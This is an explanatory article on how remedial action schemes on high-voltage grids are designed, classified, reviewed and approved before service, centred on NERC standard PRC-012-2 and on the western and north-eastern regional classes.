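# How remedial action schemes and special protection systems are validated before arming

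## What a remedial action scheme does and what arming means

A remedial action scheme (RAS) is an automatic control system on a high-voltage electricity grid. It detects disturbances that engineers specified in advance, most often the loss of an important line, and responds by disconnecting generators or customers or by reconfiguring the network. It is meant to keep one failure from growing into a wide blackout. A scheme may go a long time without acting, and when it does act, it may cut off a power station or a town where nothing was wrong. Its owner and the bodies that oversee the grid therefore need good reason to believe beforehand that it will act when it should and only then.

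### Why some remedies must be automatic

Planners design grids to a rule called N-1. A grid with N elements in service must be able to lose any one of them (a line, a transformer, a generator) and still supply its customers without overloading or destabilising what remains. Engineers call such an unexpected loss a contingency, a term that excludes planned maintenance outages. For critical areas, such as the centre of a large city, planners sometimes prepare for two simultaneous losses, which they write as N-2. In both cases the preparations must be in place beforehand because there is often no time to make them after the loss.

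Time is short because power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, and when one path opens, the others take up its share at once. *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard for these systems, gives a simple example in which a generating plant feeds a load centre over two lines, and neither line can carry the plant's full output alone. Suppose the plant produces 1,000 megawatts (MW) and each line is rated at 700 MW. With both lines in service, each carries about 500 MW. When one opens, the other must carry 1,000 MW, 300 MW above its rating. It heats up and sags, and if it trips as well, the plant loses its last connection. In a more densely meshed grid, the flow would move to the next line and might overload that one too. This uncontrolled spread of outages is called cascading.

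The plant's owner could hold output to 700 MW at all times, pay for a third line, or install a RAS that cuts at least 300 MW of generation as soon as either line is lost. On a night of low demand, with the plant at 600 MW, losing a line would overload nothing. The *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the reliability body for the western North American grid, notes that an outage that is harmless under light load may cause instability or overloads under heavy load.

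How quickly a remedial action scheme must act depends on the problem. According to WECC, it may have up to several minutes to relieve an overheating line and several seconds to stop a slow voltage collapse. Stability can be lost much faster. Conventional generators on an alternating-current grid all turn in step, and the sudden loss of a transmission path can make one group accelerate away from the rest. The scheme then usually has to act in less than a second, and sometimes within a few cycles (a cycle is a sixtieth of a second in North America).

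Neither an operator nor the control room's central computer can act that fast. The computer typically collects data from its substations every two to four seconds, so detecting a problem, selecting a response and sending a command takes at least four seconds. WECC rules it out for rapid instability and considers it a possible platform only where action can wait at least six to ten seconds.

### What counts as a RAS

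NERC's present definition of a remedial action scheme (RAS) took effect in April 2017. NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) gives the wording and the reasons for it. A RAS is "a scheme designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take ...", which may include adjusting or tripping generation, tripping load (customers' demand) and reconfiguring the network. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) describe a RAS more simply as an automated scheme that acts after a contingency to prevent outcomes such as cascading outages.

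The word "predetermined" is important in the NERC definition. Designers list the conditions and the response to each in advance, so reviewers can check that list before the scheme can act on the grid.

Two other names are common in the literature. "Special protection system" (SPS) is the older North American term, and NERC's glossary now refers the reader from SPS to RAS. The drafting team dropped it partly because it wrongly suggested that these schemes are a subset of ordinary protection systems. The engineering association IEEE generally uses "system integrity protection scheme" (SIPS), which covers more, including the underfrequency load shedding described below. According to *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, by the utility engineers Henneberg and Erwin, NERC's drafters rejected SIPS because a term new to the standards would have introduced new ambiguities. The paper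 also gives a count of 552 schemes in North America, 282 of them in the western region. The western figure dates from April 2016 and most of the others from a 2013 report, so the total is only a rough guide to scale.

The definition comes with fourteen exclusions. Three distinctions matter for what follows.

Ordinary protective relaying deals with faults, mainly short circuits. A relay measures the current and voltage on an element and, when it detects a fault, opens the circuit breakers around that element to isolate it. A RAS deals with how losing that element affects the rest of the grid, and the equipment it disconnects is usually healthy. If lightning strikes one of the two lines in the example, relays disconnect the line and the RAS trips the generators. NERC also excludes devices that disconnect a single element, such as a transformer whose oil is too hot, to protect that element from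 damage.

Underfrequency load shedding is a safety net of relays spread across the grid. When generation falls short of demand, frequency drops, and each relay disconnects a block of customers once the frequency at its own location reaches a set value. The relays don't need to identify the cause. NERC excludes this scheme and its undervoltage counterpart from its definition of a RAS because separate standards cover them. A central controller that sheds load on low voltage does count as a RAS.

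NERC also does not class a switching sequence that an operator starts as a RAS, even if it then runs automatically, because the operator made the decision and can carry out the steps by hand if the sequence fails. A function that detects predetermined conditions and takes corrective action by itself is a RAS even when it runs inside the control-room computer, though the rest of that computer is not.

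### From detection to the breaker

The parts of a scheme are often many miles apart, but the whole sequence, from the first sign of a problem to the opening of the last breaker, must finish in the time available to protect the grid.

Detection usually begins at the breakers at the ends of a line. Auxiliary contacts move with each breaker and show whether it is open or closed. If a maintenance crew isolates a breaker with its disconnect switches and then closes it, the contacts show it as closed even though it no longer connects anything, so the scheme's logic has to allow for this. Another method is to measure current, since very little flows in a line that is open at either end. The threshold must be above the small charging current that an open-ended line still draws and below the lowest flow the line carries in normal use. On a short line, or one whose flow can reverse, there may be hardly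 any gap between these two levels. Where speed matters most, designers take the signal from the relay or circuit that trips the breaker, without waiting for the breaker to move. According to WECC, this saves one to five cycles, or 17 to 80 milliseconds.

The signal then travels over optical fibre, microwave radio or a carrier wave on the power line itself. Both NERC and WECC ask for logic that prevents a lost channel or a burst of noise from triggering the scheme.

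The logic processor selects the action to take. In the simplest schemes it is a few relay contacts wired together, but in most newer ones it is a programmable controller or a similar industrial computer. Its logic is often close to a lookup table that lists which generating units to trip for the loss of a given line at a given level of loading. The processor sends a trip command to the plant, where the command energises the trip coil of a breaker, which opens and disconnects the unit from the grid. The breaker can fail to open, and WECC treats this as a credible failure that designers must provide for.

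NERC distinguishes schemes by what triggers them. An event-based scheme responds to a specific contingency, for example by tripping certain units when a particular line opens. A condition-based scheme responds to the state of the grid, such as a line loaded above its limit, and may not need a particular contingency. WECC uses finer categories. Its parameter-based schemes infer a distant event from a sudden change in a measured quantity, such as power flow or the angle between voltages at two places. Its response-based schemes monitor how the grid behaves during the disturbance and can add remedial action step by step.

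The finer division matters for validation because the schemes that have to act fastest depend most on studies completed months or years earlier. Event-based and parameter-based schemes are open-loop controls. Engineers set the size of the response beforehand, using simulations, and the scheme does not adjust it based on the result. A response-based scheme is closed-loop and can match its action more closely to the disturbance, but it is usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe one.

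### In service, armed and triggered

People who work with these schemes distinguish three states, and everyday language tends to blur them.

A scheme is in service when its owner has installed it, obtained approval for it and switched it on as a working part of the grid. It is armed when it is in service and the specified disturbance would make it act. It is triggered when the disturbance has occurred and the scheme has sent its commands. For example, the scheme at the two-line plant might be set to arm above 700 MW. At 600 MW it is in service but unarmed. If a line opens, the scheme correctly does nothing, because tripping a generator would lose power for no benefit. At 900 MW the scheme is armed, but every generator keeps running until a line opens and triggers it. NERC gives a similar example, in which a scheme must arm whenever the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Planning studies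 determine such thresholds.

Arming may be automatic or manual. In automatic arming, a controller or the control-room computer compares measured flows, voltages or breaker positions with the set criteria and arms or disarms the scheme as they change. WECC advises that the dispatcher, the operator on duty, should at least be able to see whether the scheme is armed. In manual arming, the dispatcher arms the scheme on the computer's recommendation or by following written procedures, and a printed lookup table can serve as a backup. If the scheme could shed customers at either station A or station B, it makes an initial choice that the dispatcher may override. "In service" and "armed" may mean the same thing under manual arming, but they are independent under automatic arming, so a monitoring screen has to show them separately. A few schemes have no arming step because they compute continuously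 to detect a critical change and are always ready to act.

A manually armed RAS still operates automatically. NERC points out that arming only enables the scheme, which must then detect the critical condition by itself before it acts. The dispatcher decides that the grid is in a state where the remedy might be needed, but no person then decides whether or when to apply it.

Under the North American standard, a reviewer examines a scheme's arming conditions and arming procedure before the scheme is approved and enters service. Nobody repeats the review each time the scheme arms, which may happen every afternoon in summer. Errors in arming can also stay hidden. Henneberg and Erwin note that a failure to arm does not count as a failure to operate if no remedial action was called for at the time. A scheme could therefore repeatedly fail to arm at its threshold without producing an event for anyone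 to analyse. Monitoring or the periodic tests, which cover the arming inputs, would then have to reveal the fault.

### Dependability and security

A scheme can fail by not acting when it should, or by acting when it should not. Dependability is the certainty that it operates when required, and security is the certainty that it does not operate otherwise. Security in this sense is distinct from cybersecurity and from the security of the grid as a whole. An inadvertent operation is an action that occurs without the conditions meant to trigger it.

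The two aims conflict. Suppose a single controller has a 1% chance of failing to act when needed and, over some period, a 1% chance of acting without cause. If two controllers fail independently and either can trip the generators alone, the chance of missing a real event drops to 0.01%, because both must fail, but the chance of an unwanted trip rises to about 2%, because a false signal from either is enough. If the two must agree before tripping, the chance of a missed event is about 2% and the chance of an unwanted trip is 0.01%. Three controllers with a two-out-of-three vote bring both chances down to about 0.03%, but need more equipment, wiring and testing. Real components share batteries, buildings and programming errors, so their failures are seldom fully independent and the actual gain is smaller.

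Which error is worse depends on the scheme. Dependability comes first if a missed operation would let a large plant fall out of step with the grid, but security comes first if an unwanted operation would black out a city on an ordinary day. WECC asks designers to emphasize security in the devices that detect a disturbance and start the action, while NERC treats a shortfall in either quality as an issue the owner must resolve before the scheme goes into service.

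### The life of a scheme

A scheme begins in planning studies, which identify a contingency that the grid cannot withstand on its own and work out a remedy. The owner submits the design to the Reliability Coordinator, the body with the widest real-time view of the region's grid, and needs its approval before putting the scheme into service. Operators or automatic logic then arm the scheme whenever conditions require. The owner tests it at set intervals and analyses every operation and failure to operate. Any deficiency leads to a plan to correct it. At least every five years, planners study the scheme again against the current grid, and they may confirm it, call for changes or find that it is no longer needed. Retiring the scheme also requires approval, because the grid must then withstand the original contingency without it.

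## Approval before service under the North American standard PRC-012-2

Until January 2021, no binding standard in the United States specified what a reviewer had to check before a remedial action scheme entered service. NERC had drafted one much earlier, but its standards bind companies only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and FERC would not approve that draft as written.

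### From regional criteria to a common standard

In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 reliability standards that NERC had filed. It left pending three that covered reviewing these schemes, recording them in a database and reassessing them every five years. *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) explains that all three assigned the work to regional organisations, but NERC had not submitted any of the procedures the regions would follow. FERC called such standards "fill-in-the-blank". Each region therefore decided what a review involved. FERC did approve standards that required owners to list their schemes, keep evidence of review, and analyse and correct misoperations.

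FERC also saw a possible conflict of interest, according to Henneberg and Erwin, who served on the team that drafted the new standard. The regional organisations audit companies and enforce NERC's standards against them, so a region might have to judge an owner's compliance on a scheme that the region itself had approved. The regions kept reviewing schemes anyway, each using its own process and several using their own definition of a scheme.

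NERC formed the drafting team for PRC-012-2 in early 2014. The industry voted for the standard in April 2016, and FERC approved it on 20 September 2017 in Order No. 837. It became enforceable on 1 January 2021, after a transition of about three years in which the regions handed reviews over to the Reliability Coordinators.

PRC-012-2 has nine requirements, R1 to R9. They apply to the RAS-entity (any company that owns all or part of a scheme), the Reliability Coordinator and the Planning Coordinator (which handles long-term grid studies in its area). In the table, "limited impact" refers to schemes that cannot cause or contribute to a cascading outage or a similar collapse, whether they act wrongly or fail to act.

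| Requirement | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | RAS-entity | Submit the scheme for review | Before service, functional modification or retirement |
| R2 | Reliability Coordinator | Review it and give written feedback | Four full calendar months from receipt, or an agreed schedule |
| R3 | RAS-entity | Resolve every reliability issue and obtain approval | Before service, functional modification or retirement |
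| R4 | Planning Coordinator | Evaluate each scheme against the current grid | At least every five full calendar years |
| R5 | RAS-entity | Analyse each operation or failure to operate | 120 full calendar days, or an agreed schedule |
| R6 | RAS-entity | Submit a plan to correct a deficiency | Six full calendar months |
| R7 | RAS-entity | Carry out the plan and report changes to it | The plan's own timetable |
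| R8 | RAS-entity | Perform a functional test | At least every six full calendar years (twelve for limited impact) |
| R9 | Reliability Coordinator | Update the database of schemes | At least every twelve full calendar months |

### Submission, review and decision

The owner first sends a dossier to the Reliability Coordinator for the scheme's area. If the scheme crosses a boundary between coordinators, each must review it, separately or together. Requirement R1 sets no minimum notice, but the owner cannot switch the scheme on without approval, so a late submission delays only the owner's project.

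The coordinator then has four full calendar months to respond, unless the two sides agree on a different schedule. Its feedback lists any reliability issues, which may be shortfalls in dependability or security, or poor coordination with other equipment. The coordinator approves the scheme when it has found no issues or is satisfied that the owner has resolved them all. The owner may propose a different remedy from the one the coordinator had in mind, but NERC gives the coordinator the final decision. An owner that puts a scheme into service without approval commits a violation in the most severe class. A late review by the coordinator is also a violation, and its severity rises in steps of 30 days.

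R3 sets no deadline for the owner to fix an issue or for the coordinator to respond to the fix. NERC relies on incentives to prevent delay, since the owner wants its scheme running and the coordinator knows the risk to the grid without it. The same pressure could also make a coordinator more willing to accept a doubtful fix when the grid needs the scheme soon.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, thought four months was far too long for a review. It told FERC that western reviews then took two weeks and asked for a four-week limit. FERC kept the four months so that the same period would apply across the continent, but noted that the parties could agree on a shorter one.

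MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, opposed the standard as drafted. It expected that work would be duplicated and that schemes spanning several coordinators' areas would be difficult to oversee, and it proposed that each scheme should need renewal every five years. FERC saw no reliability reason to require renewal, because R4 already requires an evaluation at that interval. A renewal rule could make an approval lapse if an evaluation were late or inconclusive, whereas approvals under PRC-012-2 have no expiry date.

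A grid with an approved scheme must still meet NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-4 at the time, which sets out how the grid must perform after each type of contingency. For certain contingencies, the standard allows planners to count on disconnecting no more than 75 MW of demand beyond what the fault itself cuts off. FERC confirmed that this limit applies whether or not a scheme does the disconnecting. Several grid operators also asked FERC to confirm that planning studies may assume every scheme works as designed, but FERC declined to interpret the planning standard in that proceeding.

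### What the owner submits

Attachment 1 of the standard lists the contents of the dossier. For the two-line plant in the earlier example, the owner would begin with maps and simplified circuit drawings that show every site involved and whether it detects the disturbance, processes the logic or carries out the action. The owner would then name the contingency (loss of either line), describe what would happen if the scheme did nothing, and state the arming condition, here plant output above 700 MW. If a scheme has no arming condition, the owner must say so. Next, the owner would describe the action, any time limit on it, and any backup measure in case part of the scheme fails.

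The owner must also summarise the technical studies that show the action works, including the study years, the grid conditions and contingencies analysed, and the date of the work. Unless the scheme has limited impact, the owner must also describe how the grid would perform if a single faulty component triggered the scheme or disabled it when it was needed. Henneberg and Erwin note that planners need to know how the scheme is built to study either case. A power-flow model of the grid doesn't show, for example, that two communication channels share one battery.

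Another item is an evaluation showing that the scheme does not interfere with other schemes or with protection and control systems. Such interference can be indirect. In NERC's example, a scheme reconfigures the network and so changes how much current flows into a short circuit. Relays elsewhere that were set for the old fault current may then no longer coordinate properly.

The rest of the dossier covers the equipment: power supplies, communications, detection settings, logic processors and monitoring. If a device serves both the scheme and another function, such as ordinary line protection, the owner has to show that maintaining the device or taking it out of service doesn't compromise the scheme. NERC suggests describing how technicians isolate the scheme's function from the others and how they account for it when upgrading the device's firmware.

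The last item is a description of the functional testing process. Neither this list nor the reviewer's checklist includes test results from the installed scheme. An owner may well test its equipment thoroughly before switching it on, but approval under R3 is based on documents, and R8 covers evidence from the hardware.

The review of a functional modification needs to cover only the proposed changes, but the owner must summarise what the scheme already does. For a retirement, the owner needs to submit only the scheme's location, the planned date and the studies that justify the decision.

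### What the reviewer checks

The coordinator works from Attachment 2, a checklist in which most items correspond to something in the dossier. For the design, it verifies that the action meets its performance objectives, that it happens fast enough and that the arming conditions suit the purpose. It also checks for adverse interactions and the effects of incorrect operation, decides whether the scheme qualifies as limited impact, and considers planned changes to the grid. For the implementation, it verifies that the logic links the right actions to the right events, that the design allows periodic testing, and that the arming procedure is clear and reliable. For the two-line plant, a reviewer might ask whether the scheme still arms if the plant's output meter fails, and the owner would need an answer because the single-component requirement covers automatic arming.

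The checklist requires that, after an unwanted operation caused by one faulty component, the grid remain stable, cascading not occur, and equipment ratings and voltage limits hold. Simulation can show whether a scheme meets these conditions. For timing and arming, however, the standard requires only that they be "appropriate" to the performance objectives. It prescribes no margin between the calculated stability limit and the arming threshold, or between the time available and the time the scheme takes. NERC describes schemes as unique and customised assemblages, which is a fair reason for not fixing one number for all of them, but without one, two competent reviewers could require different margins for the same design.

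### The case for an independent reviewer

NERC's drafters chose the Reliability Coordinator as the reviewer chiefly because it has the widest view of the grid. It knows about problems in neighbouring areas, so it is well placed to notice when schemes with different owners might interfere with each other. The drafters also wanted a reviewer with little stake in the outcome. NERC observes that a company may install a scheme for economic advantage and may not see the risks it creates. The Planning Coordinator does the kind of modelling the review needs, but it may have business ties to the owner or may have helped plan the scheme.

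The drafters' notes recommend an independent review panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, which is sensible because a fault in a scheme may lie in any of these fields. The requirement doesn't mandate a panel. The Reliability Coordinator must review the scheme against the checklist and may seek help from others, including the Planning Coordinator, even though the Planning Coordinator's possible conflicts of interest were a reason not to make it the reviewer. The Reliability Coordinator remains responsible for the review whoever assists.

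The review is limited because its evidence comes from the owner. The dossier contains a summary of the studies, and NERC advises that the full studies may not be necessary if the summary is detailed enough to convince the reviewer. PRC-012-2 does not specify which seasons or load levels the owner must simulate, how many cases it must run, or how it must show that its model matches the real grid. NERC has separate standards for modelling data and model validation, but the dossier need not show that the owner's model met them. R2 also does not require the coordinator to repeat any simulation.

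The coordinator's other duties concern the day-to-day operation of the grid, and NERC acknowledges that the coordinator is also less likely to know of long-range plans that could affect a scheme. The owner has to supply those plans as well.

When FERC approved the standard, it estimated that R2 would take each of the 15 US coordinators 16 hours of engineering and 4 hours of record-keeping a year. That would be enough engineering time to question an owner's studies, but hardly enough to reproduce them. The figures are estimates of regulatory burden, however, and actual reviews may take much longer.

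Independent review therefore catches some errors more easily than others. A coordinator can spot a conflict with a neighbour's scheme, a gap in the logic or a contingency missing from the owner's list, because these are visible from its position or in the documents themselves. An inaccurate generator model is harder to detect because it can still produce a summary that shows no problems. The coordinator's main defence is its right to request more information on any aspect of the scheme and to withhold approval until it is satisfied, which is a strong power if the reviewer knows what to ask.

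In the western region, a subcommittee of specialists can still ask such questions. It used to approve schemes but now advises the Reliability Coordinators, who make the decision, according to WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019). It reviews a scheme if the hardware spans several coordinators' areas, if a coordinator requests it, or if a failure or wrong operation could have large effects. Those include losing at least 300 MW of customers' demand or 1,000 MW of generation, or breaching voltage or frequency limits outside the coordinator's area. The two-line plant's scheme would qualify because the grid could lose all 1,000 MW if the scheme failed to act while the plant was at full output.

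The subcommittee typically meets three times a year and prefers to have the documents two weeks ahead. It can hold closed sessions if two-thirds of the members present agree. WECC argues that owners would otherwise leave out sensitive details, such as network diagrams, and the review would suffer. But closed sessions also prevent outsiders from judging how searching the questions were. Members' independence from the industry is also limited. Around 2016, the subcommittee's chair was Henneberg, an engineer at the utility NV Energy. Some reliance on peers is hard to avoid, because much of the expertise needed to review these schemes is in the companies that own them.

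### The database of schemes

R9 requires each Reliability Coordinator to keep a database of the schemes in its area. Attachment 3 sets the minimum content: the scheme's name, its owners and their contact details, the dates of service, approval and latest evaluation, the problem it addresses, the conditions that trigger it, the action it takes and whether it has limited impact. For schemes that disconnect generation or demand, NERC wants the entry to include the maximum number of megawatts disconnected.

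The coordinator's database is meant to help neighbouring companies find schemes that could affect their systems. If a scheme trips a power station in one area, power flows may shift in the next, so the company there needs to know about the scheme in advance and can then contact its owner. The entries need not include detailed settings or modelling data, so a neighbour can use them to identify a possible interaction but not to simulate it.

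PRC-012-2 does not require a continent-wide register. The western coordinators share one database, which the specialist subcommittee maintains. WECC restricts access because the data is sensitive, and expects to update the database more often than the yearly minimum, as schemes are approved or retired.

### The position in late 2026

PRC-012-2 remains the current standard, and NERC has no successor under way. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft posted for comment in August, lists nine projects to complete before a new standards process begins and thirteen to resubmit under it. None of them concerns PRC-012. One of the thirteen would modify the maintenance standard for protection equipment, which covers relays and batteries that many schemes use.

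NERC has also postponed the ten-year reviews now falling due for seven standards that took effect in 2016. PRC-012-2 is not one of them. Most standards work over the next three years will cover computational loads, cloud technologies, AI tools and the new process itself, which NERC expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027.

PRC-012-2 does not yet apply in full in British Columbia, which adopts NERC standards through its own regulator, the British Columbia Utilities Commission (BCUC). Most of the standard has been in force there since October 2021, but BCUC's *Order Number R-6-25* (2025) makes the five-yearly evaluation in R4 mandatory only from July 2028, along with the dossier and checklist items on voltage after an unwanted operation.

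## Sorting schemes by the consequences of their failure

Under PRC-012-2, owners of "limited impact" schemes do not have to document what happens when a single component fails, and they may wait twice as long between functional tests as owners of other schemes. Reviewers in the western and north-eastern regions had been sorting schemes in a similar way for years before the standard, giving the most attention to those whose failure could do the most damage.

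One reason to sort schemes this way is that expert reviewers are scarce. WECC's *Procedure and Information Required for RAS Assessment*, the guideline it used before PRC-012-2 took over, explains that classes let reviewers concentrate on the larger schemes. Another reason is that safeguards against failure make schemes more complex. NERC argues that if a scheme can do little harm, designing it to withstand a faulty component adds complexity with minimal benefit to the grid.

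Sorting schemes by the consequences of their failure depends on judging those consequences correctly. A scheme wrongly placed in a low class does not undergo the studies that might have revealed the mistake, so the classification itself needs evidence.

### The western classes

WECC sorted schemes into three classes. A wide area protection scheme was one whose failure to operate could violate WECC's planning criterion for grid performance, or cause the loss of 300 MW or more of firm load (demand the grid is committed to serve) or 1,000 MW or more of generation. A local area protection scheme was one whose failure would do none of these. A safety net dealt with extreme events, which the planning standard does not require the grid to withstand. None of the definitions set a geographical limit, despite the names "local area" and "wide area".

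*Introduction to Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) in the West* (Henneberg, Paull and Nuthalapati, 2017) shows the decision as a flow chart. The first step is to determine whether the scheme is a safety net. If it is not, it is a wide area scheme if its failure would breach the planning criterion, lose 300 MW of load or lose 1,000 MW of generation. Otherwise, it is a local scheme.

To answer these questions, a planner can simulate the critical contingency with the scheme disabled. For the two-line plant at full output, the remaining line could overload and trip, and the grid would lose all 1,000 MW. That loss is exactly at the generation limit, so the scheme falls in the wide area class. The owner could not avoid that class by installing duplicate equipment and arguing that failure was no longer credible, because WECC considered redundancy irrelevant here. This makes sense because redundancy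 makes a failure less likely without reducing the damage it would cause.

WECC took the 300 MW limit from a federal disturbance-reporting form and from NERC's categories for analysing events. It chose 1,000 MW partly because that was half the upper limit of one NERC category, and partly because no single non-nuclear generating unit in the region was that large and no western scheme tripped nuclear units at the time. Neither limit came from a study of what the western grid can survive.

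| Western class | Events it handles | Effect of failing to act | Schemes, September 2017 | Approximate north-eastern equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local area | Those the planning standard covers | Below all three limits | 185 | Type III |
| Wide area | Those the planning standard covers | Reaches at least one limit | 75 | Type I |
| Safety net | Extreme events | Not used to set the class | 19 | Type II |

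The counts come from Henneberg and colleagues and total 279 schemes, two-thirds of them local. They appear to be the latest public breakdown. WECC has since stopped assigning these classes.

A scheme's class determined how closely WECC reviewed it. For local schemes, WECC mainly confirmed that the owner had chosen the right class. Until about 2011, it generally reviewed them only when the owner asked or after a misoperation, so some older ones may have had little outside scrutiny. WECC reviewed wide area schemes in detail and safety nets slightly less closely, because a safety net that fails to act leaves the grid no worse off than the planning standard allows. If one faulty component made a safety net operate falsely, the grid still had to stay within limits. Safety nets can do serious harm when they act, as the one at California's San Onofre nuclear plant did in the 2011 blackout.

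### The north-eastern types

NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) lists the classes defined by the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), the reliability body for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada. The definitions use no megawatt figures. A Type I scheme responds to contingencies that the region designs its grid to withstand, and its misoperation or failure to operate would have a "significant adverse impact" outside the local area. A Type II scheme could have the same impact but responds to extreme contingencies. A Type III scheme has no significant adverse impact outside the local area, whichever way it fails.

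An impact is significant and adverse if it includes any of the following:

- instability of the system
- an unacceptable dynamic response or tripping of equipment
- voltages beyond emergency limits
- loadings on transmission equipment beyond emergency limits
- an unacceptable loss of load

The local area is a part of the grid that is electrically confined or connected in only one direction. Where the network is sparse, it may cover a large territory.

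Unlike WECC's definitions, NPCC's count false operation as well as failure to operate. A WECC scheme could be classed as local based on the consequences of its failure to operate, even if a false operation would have tripped a great deal of generation. But NPCC's term "unacceptable" requires more judgment from reviewers than a megawatt limit does. NPCC still maintains its own design and review criteria alongside NERC's standard. Its members approved the latest revision in October 2025, according to the *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025), published by IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

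### Limited impact under PRC-012-2

NERC's 2013 report proposed a numerical dividing line for the whole continent. A scheme would have a significant impact if its failure or inadvertent operation did any of four things:

- cut off at least 300 MW of demand beyond what the fault itself disconnected
- removed more generation than the largest single source in the interconnection, meaning the whole synchronised grid
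- made parts of the grid containing several power plants fall out of step
- set off growing oscillations

Tying the generation limit to the largest source allowed for differences in grid size. Henneberg and colleagues put demand at about 160,000 MW in the western grid and 550,000 MW in the eastern one, so 1,000 MW is about 0.6% of western demand and 0.2% of eastern demand. With the four signs, planners also didn't have to work out how far a cascade would spread.

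The first draft of PRC-012-2, on which NERC (2015) invited comments, did not sort schemes into classes. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) records that a November 2015 revision added a single category, limited impact.

A limited impact scheme is one whose inadvertent operation or failure to operate cannot cause or contribute to cascading, uncontrolled separation, angular instability (generators falling out of step), voltage instability, voltage collapse or unacceptably damped oscillations on the bulk electric system (roughly, the high-voltage grid). The owner proposes the designation and supplies the evidence, and the Reliability Coordinator decides.

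NERC's examples show that "contribute to" is less strict than it sounds. One example is a centrally controlled scheme that sheds load to prevent voltage collapse in a contained area of the bulk system. That area could collapse if the scheme failed, so the example fits the definition only if a collapse confined to a small area does not count. The standard doesn't specify how small the area must be.

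FERC asked in 2017 whether NERC should add a formal definition of "limited impact" schemes to its glossary. Bonneville and ITC, a transmission company, said it should. Bonneville complained that the standard's footnote repeated the requirement without explaining how these schemes differ from others. It suggested a definition covering schemes that affect only a local area, as defined by the owner, and no neighbouring company's part of the bulk system. This would have explicitly protected neighbours, but it would also have let the owner decide what counted as local. NERC and the utility association EEI replied that schemes vary too much for a common definition. FERC agreed, adding that no other standard uses the term and that it might reconsider if one did.

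In the same order, FERC confirmed that the designation gives no relief from the planning standard.

### How older schemes were carried over

When PRC-012-2 took effect in January 2021, schemes that had passed through regional review as local area schemes in the west or Type III schemes in the north-east were automatically designated limited impact. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) describes an early 2016 draft that would have included a Texas class, but the final standard does not include it. If all 185 western local schemes were still in service and still classed as local area schemes, about two-thirds of the region's schemes qualified without a new application.

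The change of name also loosened the requirements. The western local classification had affected only the depth of review, and schemes in that class still had to withstand the failure of a single component. As limited impact schemes, they are exempt from that requirement and the matching one for unwanted operation, and they need a functional test only every twelve years instead of six. FERC noted that NERC had not submitted the regional criteria for approval, so the looser requirements depend on definitions that FERC did not review. WECC and the western Reliability Coordinators still encourage owners to design limited impact schemes to withstand a single failure.

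Under Part 4.1.3 of the standard, the Planning Coordinator must later verify, in its five-yearly evaluation, that neither inadvertent operation nor failure to operate would cause or contribute to any of the six outcomes. WECC's old definition left out inadvertent operation. For schemes already in service in January 2021, the first evaluation was due by the end of 2025. NERC leaves the method to the Planning Coordinator, so these evaluations may vary in rigour.

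Owners of other existing schemes have to apply to be excused from future single-component tests. According to NERC's guidance, they must first show that the grid would meet the single-component requirements if a part malfunctioned or failed.

### A worked case: one overloaded line

NERC illustrates the category with a scheme that trips generation or sheds load to relieve one overloaded transmission line. Such a scheme might trip a 150 MW plant when the loss of one line pushes a neighbouring line to 120% of its rating.

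The owner must first show that the grid can tolerate the scheme acting when it should not, such as by disconnecting a plant on an ordinary day with every line in service. The loss must not, for example, make frequency or voltage unstable. This is usually easy to show for a single generating unit, since planners must already allow for the loss of any one unit. It is harder if the scheme controls several plants. NERC warns that the worst results often occur when every programmed action happens at once, so a sound study would simulate tripping all the plants together.

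The scheme could also fail to act when the first line goes out. The plant would then keep running and the neighbouring line would stay at 120% of its rating. The owner must show that this overload does no harm to the bulk system outside a contained area that studies have already identified. A convincing study would also assume that the overloaded line eventually trips, and would trace where its power goes. The scheme can qualify only if the damage stays inside the area and no lines beyond it begin to overload.

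If a component of an ordinary scheme fails, the grid must still meet the planning standard's requirements for the original event, which normally means that no line can exceed its rating. The limited impact category allows some local damage that the standard would otherwise forbid.

### Thresholds, shared faults and growing load

Any fixed limit treats some similar schemes differently. Under WECC's load test, a scheme whose failure would black out 290 MW of load was local, while one that would black out 310 MW was wide area. The planning criterion partly offset this by also counting a small scheme as wide area if its failure caused severe voltage problems. PRC-012-2 has no megawatt limit, but reviewers may disagree about whether a given failure would "contribute to" a cascade.

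The west now uses both approaches. WECC has kept the old megawatt figures as triggers for review by its specialist subcommittee, and since 2019 they have covered incorrect operation as well as failure to act. The limited impact decision is separate, so the two-line plant's scheme could go to the subcommittee and still have limited impact if the grid can absorb the loss.

Some grid operators limit the size of a scheme's action. Levitt, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity*, a presentation to FERC staff, report that the Southwest Power Pool allows a scheme that replaces a network upgrade to shed at most 200 MW of load and 600 MW of generation.

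Neither megawatt limits nor the limited impact test accounts well for several small schemes that share a weakness. For example, four schemes that can each disconnect 250 MW of customers might all use the same model of controller. Each is below 300 MW, but a faulty software update that triggered all four would cut off 1,000 MW. PRC-012-2 assesses the effects of failure one scheme at a time. It also requires every scheme, including those with limited impact, to avoid adverse interactions with others, but schemes with the same software fault can fail together without interacting. The link might not appear in the Reliability Coordinator's database either, because the database isn't required to include controller models, software versions or communication routes. A coordinator can ask for these details, but the checklist has no item that would lead it to look for equipment shared between schemes.

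Levitt and colleagues tell FERC staff that limited impact schemes "can generally be added without concerns". That is reasonable for a single scheme whose effects a reviewer has studied, but less safe as a rule for adding many schemes, especially if they come from the same supplier.

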